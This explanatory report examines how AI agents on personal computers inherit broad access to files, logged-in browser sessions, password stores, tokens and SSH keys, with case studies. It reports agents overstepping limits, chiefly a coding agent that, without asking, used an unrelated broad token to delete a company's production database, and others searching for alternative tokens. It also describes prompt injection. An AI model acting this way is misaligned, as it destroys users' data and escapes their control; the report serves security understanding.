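# Why users underestimate what an agent with access to their computer can damage

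## What an agent on a personal computer can reach

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or operating a browser. Agents now work on ordinary people's computers. In November 2026, for example, Google gave its Gemini app for the Mac the ability to operate other programs. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents this as help with repetitive tasks, and *Google Brings Gemini Computer Use to Mac, Expanding Its AI Agent Capabilities* (Clarke, 2026) describes an agent that clicks through apps and works with local files.

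An agent on a personal computer needs machine access, which is permission to act on the computer, usually with the user's own rights. Its exposure is everything it could read, change, delete or do in the user's name, even if it never does. On a desktop computer, a program's exposure depends much more on who started it than on what it is for. Someone who grants an agent access to rename a folder of invoices tends to think only of the invoices, although the agent's exposure is larger.

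### Rights attach to the user account

Desktop operating systems mostly grant rights to user accounts, not to individual programs. A program runs under the account of the person who starts it, and when it tries to open a file, the system mainly checks whether that account may open the file, not whether the program needs it. A music player can therefore generally read the same tax return as the accounting software.

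A program's inherited permissions are the rights it gets because the user started it, whether or not its task needs them. Security researchers also call them ambient authority. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper about letting agents work in disposable copies of a desktop, lists what these permissions commonly expose: personal files, browser cookies, SSH keys and access tokens. The cookies include session cookies, which tell a website that the user has already logged in. SSH keys are files that prove identity when logging in to another computer or a code host. Access tokens are strings that let a program use an account or service without a password.

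The arrangement is decades old, and malware aside, it was tolerable because most programs did only what their developers had written. The music player could read the tax return but contained no instruction to do so. An agent chooses its actions as it works, based on a request in ordinary language and whatever it reads along the way, so nobody can check beforehand which of its rights it will use. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* compares this with the workplace and argues that employees never get unrestricted access to data and networks. "Never" is too strong for many small offices, but the essay reasonably adds that people rarely share their full privileges even with humans they trust.

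Some protections limit what a program can do even when it runs under the user's account. The oldest is the administrator prompt. An ordinary account may not alter the operating system, so a program that tries to do so triggers a request for a password or confirmation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the Unix version, in which a user with limited rights temporarily gains more for a specific task. The prompt protects the system and other people's accounts on the same machine, but it does little for the user's own documents, mail and browser data, because the ordinary account already owns those.

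Macs also restrict which files apps can open. Since macOS 10.15, an app has needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Users can waive such limits for a particular app by granting it Full Disk Access. An app with another permission, Device Control and Data Access, can read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to Apple's description in macOS 27.2, which Hackett (2026) reproduces in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*.

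Apple has begun to tighten both settings, partly because of agents. In October 2026 it announced that Full Disk Access would require "very explicit user action" (quoted in Moren, 2026, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*). *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple worried some developers used the permission in ways that could expose files, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk, and that more autonomous agents would make this worse. In November 2026, a test version of macOS 27.3 let users choose which folders or apps a program may reach. In its notice to developers, Apple warned that full access "puts all of the data on [a user's] Mac at risk" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*).

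The change applies only to new requests. If a person gave an app Full Disk Access in 2025, the app keeps that access and the person never sees the new warning. Tsai, who develops Mac software, also regrets that Apple offers no read-only option, so an app that only needs to read a folder gets permission to change it.

On Android and iOS phones, by contrast, an app declares the permissions it wants, and the user has to grant them before the app can reach the data or feature concerned. By default, one app cannot open another's private files. A desktop user can get similar protection by running an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, but the user or the agent's maker has to set it up.

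### Coding agents, computer-use agents and browser agents

How far inherited permissions stretch in practice depends on the tools an agent has for using them.

A coding agent writes and runs software, working mainly through files and typed commands. The user points it at one project folder, but a command it runs can normally touch whatever the user's account can. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a setting called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent in this mode reads and searches files, and edits files inside the project, without a separate check. A second AI model reviews commands, web requests and file operations outside the project before they go ahead. That review can stop an action, but it doesn't change what the account is allowed to do. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*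 that Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans from August 14, 2026. Before that, Claude Code asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file.

A computer-use agent operates the graphical interface as a person would, by viewing the screen, moving the pointer and typing. It can reach every program it is allowed to control and any account open in that program. If the user is already logged in to a mail client, for example, the agent needs no password to use it. The agent can also read whatever is on the screen. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* points out that this may include private messages and notifications, which an agent can capture instantly whatever its task.

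The distinction between these types is changing. In October, GitHub (2026) announced that its coding agent, Copilot, could now also click, type and navigate across desktop applications, and demonstrated this with an expense report in the Safari browser. Copilot asks for approval before it controls an app, and on a Mac it needs permission to record the screen. But approval is given per app, so a user who approves the browser for an expense report has presumably also given Copilot access to everything else open in it.

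What a browser agent can reach depends on which accounts are logged in to the browser it uses. With no logins, it reaches the public web. In the user's everyday browser, it also reaches the accounts the user has left logged in, which for many people matter more than the files on their disk. A user could reasonably overlook this and think a browser agent is the safest type, because it may be unable to open files on the disk. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts these logged-in sessions among the main security risks of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run themselves. OpenClaw does not fit any single type, since it handles files, controls a browser, sends messages through services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and keeps transcripts of earlier sessions that may also contain sensitive information.

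### How much of this reach a task uses

*CreepScope* (2026), a study of permissions that agents hold after they have stopped needing them, offers a notation for the excess. It treats a permission as a combination of a service, an action, a target and the limits on that action. Let A be the set of permissions within the agent's reach at a given step, through any credential that is active at the time, and let P be the smallest set that the step requires. The excess E is then everything in A that is not in P:

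E = A ∖ P

*CreepScope* distinguishes A from G, the permissions that someone explicitly granted, and X, the permissions that the agent actually uses. On a personal computer, the problem is the gap between G and A, because A includes whatever the account and its stored logins allow, not just what the user granted. The study's simulator has no stored logins and sets G equal to A, so it does not measure that gap.

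Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring A and X on a desktop in May 2026. They took tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 jobs in browsers, office programs, media players and programming tools, and counted the files and system calls that an agent and a human used to do the same work. System calls are requests that a program makes to the core of the operating system, for instance to open a file or a network connection. The unrestricted machine offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The agent and the human each used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than the total, or at most one in a hundred.

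The 100,000 files are the entire file system of a test machine. They include system files that an ordinary account can read but not change, and presumably not the years of mail and photographs on a real person's computer. Neither count measures the value of the files, and a single SSH key can matter more than all the icons and fonts on the disk. The measurements also show what particular runs used, which is not quite the same as what the tasks needed. Huang and colleagues add that recordings of humans miss the automation scripts that agents use, and that installing software or configuring the system requires irregular access across the disk. For browsing and editing, the gap between the two counts is too wide for these corrections to close, because such tasks rarely need SSH keys or unrelated projects.

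Excess permissions are also common outside AI. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they should. The paper also explains that a fixed set of permissions works poorly for general-purpose agents, because the same agent may summarize a report and later repair a program, and permissions broad enough for both tasks are too broad for either one.

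### How many people grant access

Good figures on how many people have given an agent free access to their computer are hard to find. The closest are in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, for which Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed UK adults about chatbots in June and July 2024 through Prolific, an online survey panel. They screened 3,270 people, a sample close to representative in age, gender and ethnicity, and found 1,166 who used a chatbot at least once a week. After quality checks, 906 remained. Of the 763 who used a chatbot in their leisure time, 119 (15.6%) had given it access to another program, as had 142 of the 601 (23.6%) who used one at work. In both settings, people commonly connected calendars and email clients.

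Some of these users, 63 in leisure time and 72 at work, had also given the chatbot material they had not written. Grosse and Ebert consider this combination the riskiest because hostile text in the material could affect the connected program. Among work users, the only significant predictor of granting access was whether the workplace allowed chatbots. Self-rated technical skill and concern about security were not significant predictors.

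The survey relies on self-reports, and it asked about a chatbot connected to a mailbox or calendar, which is much less access than an agent has when it runs on the user's computer. It is also more than two years old and predates the 2026 products described above. The share is probably higher now, but how much higher is unknown.

### Kinds and causes of damage

An agent with too much access can do three kinds of damage. It can disclose information to someone who should not have it. It can destroy data or settings, or make them unusable. It can also act in the user's name, by sending, buying, publishing or submitting something that other people assume the user did.

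These kinds of damage differ most in how far they can be repaired. A backup can reverse much of the destruction. After a disclosure, the user can change a password but cannot make a stranger forget a medical letter. A sent message or a completed payment is on other people's systems, which the user doesn't control. Huang and colleagues found this limit in their own software, which can return a whole desktop to an earlier state but cannot take back an email or an online payment. Jin and colleagues' classification of attackers' aims hides this difference by grouping unauthorized messages with deleted files under "destructive execution".

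Drawing on its work on Claude Code, Anthropic describes several reasons an agent might do damage, with cases adapted from an internal incident log. One is that the agent misunderstands what it is acting on. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster, though it could have been someone else's. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or document, and the agent treats it as an instruction. An agent that follows this text works for the attacker with the user's rights.

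Overreach is harder to spot, because the agent is pursuing the right goal by means the user would not have approved. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, started searching for other access tokens that might work. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic also lists a model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause, but wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice.

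An agent can do the same kinds of damage whether it is confused, hijacked or overeager, because it can reach the same files and logins in each case.

### The size of a loss and its probability

The expected loss from using an agent is roughly the probability of each harmful event times the loss it would cause, summed over all such events. A more capable model, better resistance to prompt injection and a second model that reviews actions mainly lower the probabilities. What the agent can reach limits how large the losses can be.

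Suppose an agent makes a damaging error once in 10,000 tasks. The worst of these errors might take an afternoon of reinstalling software to fix on a spare laptop with no logins, but could take months to repair on a computer logged in to its owner's mail, bank and work accounts. Making the agent ten times as reliable would make these errors less frequent without reducing the damage the worst one could do.

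Watching an agent complete tasks safely helps people estimate how often it fails, but not how much damage a failure would do. Someone who has watched it finish 200 similar tasks without harm can conclude, with about 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such tasks is below 1.5%. This estimate comes from the usual rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials and assumes that the trials are independent. They are no longer independent once an attacker is choosing when to act.

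People can misjudge either the probability of damage or its size. Evidence on the probability is thin and goes out of date with each new model. Grosse and Ebert noted that actual attacks through chatbots appeared rare, and cautioned that risky behavior does not translate directly into actual risk. The misjudgment discussed here is mainly about size, which a user can assess without predicting how any model will behave, by asking what a stranger could reach by sitting down at the unlocked computer.

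## Logged-in sessions and stored passwords

An agent working in a user's browser rarely needs a password, because the browser is still logged in from yesterday or last week. Like a stranger at an unlocked computer, it can open the user's email, online shopping account and probably their employer's chat.

### What happens when a person logs in

The web's basic protocol does not connect one page request to the next, so a site that relied only on passwords would have to ask for one at every click. *Device Bound Session Credentials*, a draft from the web standards consortium W3C, explains that web applications store data on the user's device to avoid this.

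When a person logs in, the site checks their username and password against its records. If the account uses multi-factor authentication, the site also requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone. If these checks succeed, the site opens a session. In a common design, it generates a long random string, records which account the string belongs to, and sends it to the browser as a session cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to each later request to that site, and the site uses the string to identify the account without checking the password again.

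The site decides how long a login lasts. Banks commonly end a session after a few minutes of inactivity, while other sites keep people logged in much longer to spare them from retyping passwords. A long-lived session can last for weeks, according to Balliauw's *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (2026). The sample login cookie in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Google's guide for web developers, lasts 30 days, though this is an illustration and not a measurement of real sites. Some sites also extend the session whenever the person returns, so someone who uses an account daily may go months without entering a password.

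Closing a tab or shutting the laptop usually leaves the session open, while logging out normally ends it. Some sites, but not all, end sessions on other devices when the user changes the password.

### Why multi-factor authentication does not protect an open session

A session cookie is usually a bearer token, which means that the site accepts it from anyone who presents it. Someone who steals a session cookie skips the login altogether, while someone who steals a password may still have to get past a second factor. A stolen cookie can therefore be much more powerful than a stolen password, as Helme (2026) points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials*. This is true even if the account has a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password, because the site still gives the browser a session cookie after the login.

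Multi-factor authentication makes a guessed or leaked password far less useful to someone on another computer. But it checks users when they log in, so it doesn't stop an agent from using a session that is already open.

Many sites ask users to confirm their identity again before a sensitive step, such as changing the password or paying someone new, and some react when a session appears in another country. Reading old mail seldom triggers either check. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Google engineers Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) write that the older defense against session theft was to detect it afterward, and that persistent attackers could often evade detection. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes passkeys, treats session protection as a complement to a strong login.

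CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests its customers' software, wrote in a January 2023 incident report that malware on an engineer's laptop had stolen a "valid, 2FA-backed SSO session". Single sign-on (SSO) lets an employee log in once and then use many company systems, and two-factor authentication (2FA) requires two proofs of identity. The engineer had already provided both proofs, so the intruder could use the stolen session to impersonate the engineer from another location.

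The malware got onto the laptop on December 16, 2022, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. The intruder apparently explored CircleCI's systems on December 19 and copied data on December 22. CircleCI had its first warning a week later, when a customer reported suspicious activity involving its GitHub access. By January 4 the company had traced the intrusion to the laptop, and it advised all customers to replace the secrets they had stored with CircleCI.

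One session gave the intruder so much access because the engineer's job included creating access tokens for the systems that served customers. The intruder used such tokens to reach databases containing customers' own keys and tokens for other services. The data was encrypted, but the intruder obtained the encryption keys too. When CircleCI published its report, fewer than five customers had told the company of unauthorized access to their other systems. The company said it could not know whether the intruder had used the remaining keys and tokens.

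CircleCI cut off the engineer's access, then nearly everyone's access to those systems, and added authentication steps for the few employees who kept it. It intended these steps to help even if an attacker had stolen a session that had already passed multi-factor authentication. The company called the incident a failure of systems and declined to blame the engineer. No AI agent was involved, but one running on that laptop could have had access to the same session.

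### Copying a session and using it in place

The CircleCI intruder copied a session and used it elsewhere. A copied session keeps working when its owner's computer is off, until the session expires or someone ends it. The W3C draft describes this kind of theft as a common threat at scale, because abuse from another machine evades detection on the user's computer.

An agent working in the user's everyday browser can use the accounts the user is logged in to without seeing or copying a cookie or password. When the agent opens the mail site, the browser attaches the cookie as it would for the user, and the site receives a request from the usual device and network address. A user can therefore truthfully be told that an agent has no access to passwords, even though it can read their mail and place orders in their name.

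An agent that uses a logged-in session in the user's own browser is easier to stop than one that copies the session or password elsewhere, because the use ends when the agent loses access to the browser. But a site's checks for unfamiliar devices or countries are unlikely to flag it, because the activity comes from the user's usual device and country.

An agent may be able to use the logged-in sessions in an open browser and also copy the stored cookies, if the permissions it inherits cover both. Someone who takes control of such an agent through prompt injection could then misuse those sessions on the user's computer and steal the cookies from it.

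### What a password store protects against

A password store is either part of the browser or a separate password manager. Both kinds normally encrypt the passwords, so a thief with a locked laptop generally cannot read them. Both also offer to fill in passwords, which lets people use a different long password for each account, so that a leak at one shop does not expose their other accounts. Because the store matches each password to a web address, it normally won't offer the bank's password to an imitation of the bank's site.

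These protections work against outsiders and against anyone facing a locked computer. But the store has to decrypt a password to fill it in, and once unlocked it may do so for any person or program operating the computer with the user's rights. Many password managers lock themselves again after a while or ask for a fingerprint before showing a password, which shortens the period of exposure but does not eliminate it. Browsers often rely on the computer's own login to protect saved passwords, so there may be no separate lock during a working day.

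Logging out of an account may protect it less than the user expects when an agent can use the browser. If the browser fills in the saved username and password, the agent may only have to press the login button. Multi-factor authentication applies because this is a new login, but it helps only if the agent cannot reach the second proof. If the same password store also generates the code, the agent can reach it.

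An employee of the Walt Disney Company kept passwords for home and work in an online account, and in 2024 a hacker got into it. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025) summarizes the hacker's plea agreement. He had published a program that supposedly created AI art but also gave him access to the computers of people who installed it. After the employee downloaded it to a personal computer, the hacker got into the account with the passwords and into the employee's account on Slack, the chat service that Disney used. In May 2024 he downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of Disney's Slack channels. In July he threatened the employee, got no answer, and published the data together with the employee's bank, medical and personal information. A court later sentenced him to 15 months in prison, MyNewsLA reported.

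The Wall Street Journal's *A Disney Worker Downloaded an AI Tool* (2025) reports that the hacker ran up charges on the employee's credit cards and published every login in his password manager, 1Password. Strangers used the logins to fill his social media accounts with abuse, and someone hijacked his children's Roblox accounts. One of the published logins gave access to the cameras inside his home. He spent days resetting hundreds of passwords. Disney fired him after examining his work laptop, citing misconduct that he denies, and he lost his health insurance and about $200,000 in bonuses.

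Prosecutors date the download to April or May 2024, while the newspaper dates it to February. Neither account establishes exactly how the attacker got into Slack. Prosecutors mention stolen login information, and the newspaper mentions both the password manager and session cookies. The distinction made little difference to the employee, since his home computer gave access to both. Disney's security team found nothing suspicious on his company laptop, but the attacker had already taken the company's messages through his account.

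Many of his accounts, including his email, had multi-factor authentication, but 1Password supplied the second factor for them. 1Password itself required only a username and password, because he had not turned on its second factor. According to the newspaper, he realized this only while investigating the break-in.

A second factor on 1Password might not have saved the employee. A customer, racerx_2502, raised the case on the company's forum in *Did 1Password get hacked?*. A reply in 1Password's name said that the company had not been hacked, and that the attacker had captured the employee's password on the employee's own device and used it to log in. Another participant argued that a second factor would have been useless, because 1Password asks for it only when someone first sets up the app on a device. That objection is fair if the attacker opened the password store on the employee's computer.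 If he logged in from his own, the second factor might have stopped him. Neither the reply nor the newspaper specifies which he did.

### What people understand about who is logged in

The Disney employee had followed much of the usual advice and still misjudged what his second factors depended on. It is less clear whether most people would make the same mistake. *Account Security Interfaces* (Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research on multi-factor authentication, much of it about setup. One study found that only 6.4% of Google users had turned it on at the time, and another found that people struggled to set it up. Neither result shows what people think it protects once they are logged in.

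Daffalla and colleagues examined the pages where a service lists an account's logged-in devices, open sessions and recent security events. In principle, these pages let anyone check who has access to their account. The researchers worked with a New York clinic that helps survivors of intimate partner abuse, many of whom had reason to fear that a partner was reading their accounts. From 220 transcripts of consultations between May 2019 and June 2022, they selected 28 in which a survivor and a trained volunteer went through such pages at Google, Facebook, Apple or WhatsApp. These covered 22 survivors and 19 volunteers.

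Some survivors did not know that the pages existed. One learned only later that her abuser had been logged in to her Facebook account and reading her messages "the entire time". She said she could have checked the list of devices but hadn't thought of it.

Those who found the lists often could not interpret them. One survivor saw an old phone that had been in a box in a cabinet for months, and asked, "If the phone isn't turned on, is it still somehow logged in?" It can be, because switching off a phone does not end its session. But the service may also list a device that no longer has access, and the survivor had no easy way to tell whether the phone still did. Another survivor was puzzled by a second Mac, and the volunteer explained that two browsers on one computer can show up as two devices. A third worried about an iPad in an unfamiliar city and wondered whether it was really a phone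 bought refurbished.

The volunteers got lost too. Facebook spread this information over five pages, and the services used terms such as "trusted", "recognized" and "authorized" for overlapping ideas. Still, the pages helped one survivor recognize an abuser's phone by the country it had logged in from, and helped another discover that the recovery phone number on her Google account was her husband's.

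The study did not score how well people read the lists, so it gives no percentage who can read them correctly. The researchers also chose the transcripts because these pages came up in them, and people under threat from a partner differ from the general public. But the people in the transcripts were unusually motivated to find an intruder and had a trained helper on the line, so most people looking at the same page alone would probably do no better.

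In experiments between August 2022 and February 2023, Daffalla and colleagues found that someone able to log in to an account could hide or disguise the access in some form on all four services, so even a careful reader of the services' pages could be misled. They reported the problems to the companies, which may have changed the pages since.

Alerts about new logins have similar problems. Daffalla and colleagues cite interviews by Redmiles with 67 people whose accounts Facebook had flagged for suspicious logins. The alerts contained so little information that people took them for false alarms and did nothing. Daffalla and colleagues also cite research by Markert and colleagues, in which people wanted to hear about suspicious logins but often could not tell why they got an email alert, and could tire of such messages.

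For someone using an agent, the larger difficulty is that all these tools report devices and logins, and an agent working in the user's own browser normally adds neither. The list still shows the user's laptop, and the user can't tell from it when they were reading mail and when the agent was.

### Encrypted cookies and device-bound sessions

Browser makers have concentrated on making sessions harder to steal, partly by encrypting the cookies saved on the disk. Since 2024, Chrome on Windows has tied this encryption to the browser itself, so another program cannot read the cookies simply by running under the same user account. Ackerman and colleagues still concluded in April 2026 that no operating system can reliably prevent cookie theft with software alone. According to the W3C draft, the more general reason is that browsers usually have no way to store login data securely against software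 with the same privileges.

The newer method, called a device-bound session, is meant to make stolen cookies useless on other computers. At login, the browser creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in a security chip in the computer, and the website receives the matching public key. The site issues cookies that expire quickly, and the browser must prove that it holds the private key to get a new one. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can't renew it, so it soon stops working. The user doesn't have to set up or click anything.

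Google made device-bound sessions publicly available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026. In May it turned them on by default for customers of Workspace, its office service, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Google then began a gradual rollout in Chrome for the Mac, which was still under way in September. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in theft of protected sessions but give no figures.

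Device-bound sessions work only if the website supports them as well as the browser. Report URI, a web security service, has offered them at every login since September 1, 2026, and believes it is one of the first sites outside Google to do so. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were device-bound, according to *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026). Helme cautions that most of Report URI's users are security professionals and developers, whose browsers are not typical. Most other sites have not adopted the method, so their share is presumably close to zero. Balliauw reported that server support in Microsoft's .NET 11, which many developers use to build websites, was still experimental in September.

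In April, Ackerman and colleagues wrote that they were still extending the method to single sign-on sessions, the kind stolen from CircleCI's engineer. The extension would keep a session bound to the same device when a person logs in to one service through another. The team was also exploring support for computers without a suitable security chip.

Device binding doesn't restrict an agent in the user's browser. An earlier version of the W3C draft lists preventing "temporary access to the browser session" by an attacker on the device as a non-goal. The aim is to force malware to act on the victim's own computer, where security software has a better chance of catching it. An agent already acts there with the user's permission, and the browser proves possession of the key for the agent as it does for the user. Device binding also doesn't protect stored passwords. A thief who copies one can still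 use it to start a new session on another computer, unless the site asks for a second proof that the thief doesn't have.

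## Access tokens and SSH keys left on the computer

Many programs log in to online services without a browser. A developer's tool might publish a new version of a website every hour, including at night, when nobody is there to type a password or a code, so it needs a credential it can present on its own. This is usually an access token for an online service, and often an SSH key for another computer or a code host. Device-bound sessions protect neither, because they apply to browser cookies.

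### Why tools keep credentials

A service often issues a token to a tool after the user signs in once in the browser, with multi-factor authentication if the account has it. With other services, the user creates a token on a web page and pastes it into the tool's settings. Either way, the token then works much like a session cookie, and the service normally accepts it without a second authentication factor. Some tools save the token in the operating system's encrypted store, but many write it as plain text to a file that any program running under the same user account can read.

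Official setup guides often tell users to put keys directly into a settings file. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, found this in guides for popular connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside services. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), also identified 24,008 different credentials in MCP settings files that people had published on GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when GitGuardian detected them.

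People tend to leave stored credentials active. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that people had exposed on GitHub and that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Many teams don't replace a token because they would have to update every program that uses it, and any program they missed would stop working. Someone with a single laptop has fewer programs to update, but also has little reason to remember the token, since they never have to enter it again.

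### Scope and lifetime

A token's scope, the list of actions it permits, determines what someone can do with it. Its lifetime determines for how long.

People usually can't tell from a token stored on the computer what it permits or when it expires. A token that can read one calendar and a token that can delete every project in an account may both look like 40 random characters. The service keeps the record of what each token permits, so the owner has to log in and find the right settings page, which may list little more than a name the owner once chose. A name like "website domains" describes the token's intended use, but the token may permit much more. Some tokens do contain their expiry date, but in an encoded form that people can't read at a glance.

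How long tokens stayed valid made a large difference after Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that began spreading on November 24, 2025, through npm, the public library from which JavaScript programmers download code. The worm copied credentials from developers' computers and from build servers, which assemble and test software automatically. According to *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, one part of the stolen data contained up to 400,000 distinct strings, about 2.5% of which were genuine credentials. More than half of these credentials were short-lived tokens, which expire even if nobody notices the theft. By December 1, only 25 of the short-lived tokens still worked, while more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens did.

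The same worm took a GitHub token from Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency. The token had administrative rights over the company's entire GitHub organization. The worm also took the credentials for publishing Trust Wallet's browser extension. On December 25, Trust Wallet reported that a malicious update to the extension had led to $7 million in thefts. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* connects the stolen credentials to the malicious update and quotes Trust Wallet's finding that the two incidents were likely related. Either credential could have let the thieves tamper with the extension, because each permitted far more than reading data.

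### What an SSH key opens

An SSH key has two parts. The private key is a file on the user's computer, and the user installs the matching public key on each machine or service that should accept it. At login, the user's computer uses a calculation to prove that it has the private key, without sending the key.

An SSH key usually gives its holder a command line on another computer, with the rights of the account where the user installed it. The holder can then read and change files, run programs and sometimes administer the whole machine, depending on those rights. On a code host, a key attached to a personal account normally gives access to every repository the account can reach, including an employer's private ones. Many people install the same public key in several places, and the private key file doesn't list those places.

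A passphrase encrypts the private key file, so a thief who copies the file also has to guess the passphrase. Many keys have no passphrase, often because an unattended program needs to use the key and could not type one. If a key has one, a helper program commonly keeps the unlocked key in memory so that the user doesn't have to retype the passphrase at every login. While the key is in memory, an AI agent running commands as the user can generally log in with it too, without reading the file or knowing the passphrase. Users can require confirmation for each use, or keep the key on a small hardware device that they have to touch, but they have to set up either protection themselves.

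An ordinary SSH key doesn't expire, so a server accepts it until someone removes the public key from that server. Suppose a freelancer made a key in 2022 to repair a client's website. If the client never removed the public key, the freelancer's private key still gives access to the server in 2026, and the freelancer may have forgotten the file exists. Deleting the file from the laptop doesn't disable copies in old backups. Organizations can issue SSH certificates that expire, but a person who follows a typical tutorial creates a permanent key.

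### The deletion at PocketOS

On Friday, April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, used a forgotten token to delete the working database of PocketOS, a small company. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, published a long account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that weekend.

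According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent took nine seconds to delete a volume that held the production data customers were using.

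The backups disappeared with it because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Its documentation warned that wiping the volume would delete them. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

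Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's explanation after the event is not a reliable record of how it decided. The account of what the agent did doesn't depend on that explanation. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, likewise writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

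Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion also made the customer's backups appear unavailable on screen. Crane had every reason to think the loss was permanent, but it lasted about three days, and he was lucky that Railway had a copy he didn't know about.

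Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests from programs took effect immediately. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to make each token's access level clearer to the person creating it.

### Who could have known what the token allowed

Crane believed he had a token for managing domains. He writes that PocketOS had "no idea" it could do anything else and would never have stored it had it known. The token had Railway's broadest scope, which covered everything in the account across every workspace. Crane had judged the token by its purpose, and everyday use would not have corrected him, because the token added and removed domains as he expected. Directly testing whether it could also delete the production data would have meant trying to delete that data.

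The two companies disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by action, environment or resource, so every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only in a single workspace or project, and some that work only in one environment of a project. "The right scope existed," he writes, but the process of creating a token didn't make it obvious which to choose.

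Abdelwahab's list contradicts Crane on environments. But the narrower tokens on it restrict only where they work, not which actions they permit, and none is just for domains. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it would have been useless for the live service's domains. One restricted to production would presumably still have let an agent delete the production volume. Railway also lets users grant outside apps more specific permissions, though Abdelwahab describes this as a way for apps to act on a user's behalf, not as a substitute for tokens like Crane's.

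Railway was therefore much better placed to know the token's scope. It had designed the permissions, and it controlled the page where Crane created the token, which was the one time he was likely to be thinking about permissions. It could have warned him there that the token could delete his data. Railway's website may have made matters worse, because anyone who had read there that deletions could be undone had little reason to expect a token to bypass the delay.

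Crane was better placed to know which files the agent could reach, and he could have kept a recent backup outside Railway. The documentation included a warning about backups, though he reasonably complains that it was buried. In his post, he writes much less about these choices than about the failings of Railway and Cursor. His project rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive steps without a request, but they did not reduce what the token allowed.

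Crane gave the agent access to the computer, where the token was already stored, and Railway had given that token permission to delete volumes. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article asked why anyone would give an AI agent that permission, but Crane had never made that decision.

### How many live credentials attackers found

The most detailed counts of credentials on developers' machines come from attacks in which malware posted what it stole on public GitHub pages, where security companies could analyze it.

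In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, that collected credentials from the systems that installed them. GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 different credentials from 1,079 systems, or about two per system, and half still worked when it analyzed them. Macs made up 85% of the infected systems, which suggests that most were people's own computers rather than build servers. But the malware needed a GitHub token from the victim to post the stolen credentials, so every system in the sample had at least one token, and the figures can't show how many developers' computers have none.

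Few owners cancelled their tokens quickly. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the pages that exposed them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. Many owners didn't know about the leak. Wiz contacted more than 50 severely affected organizations, and the vast majority said they hadn't heard of it before. Meanwhile, the attackers used stolen tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. Many contained more credentials.

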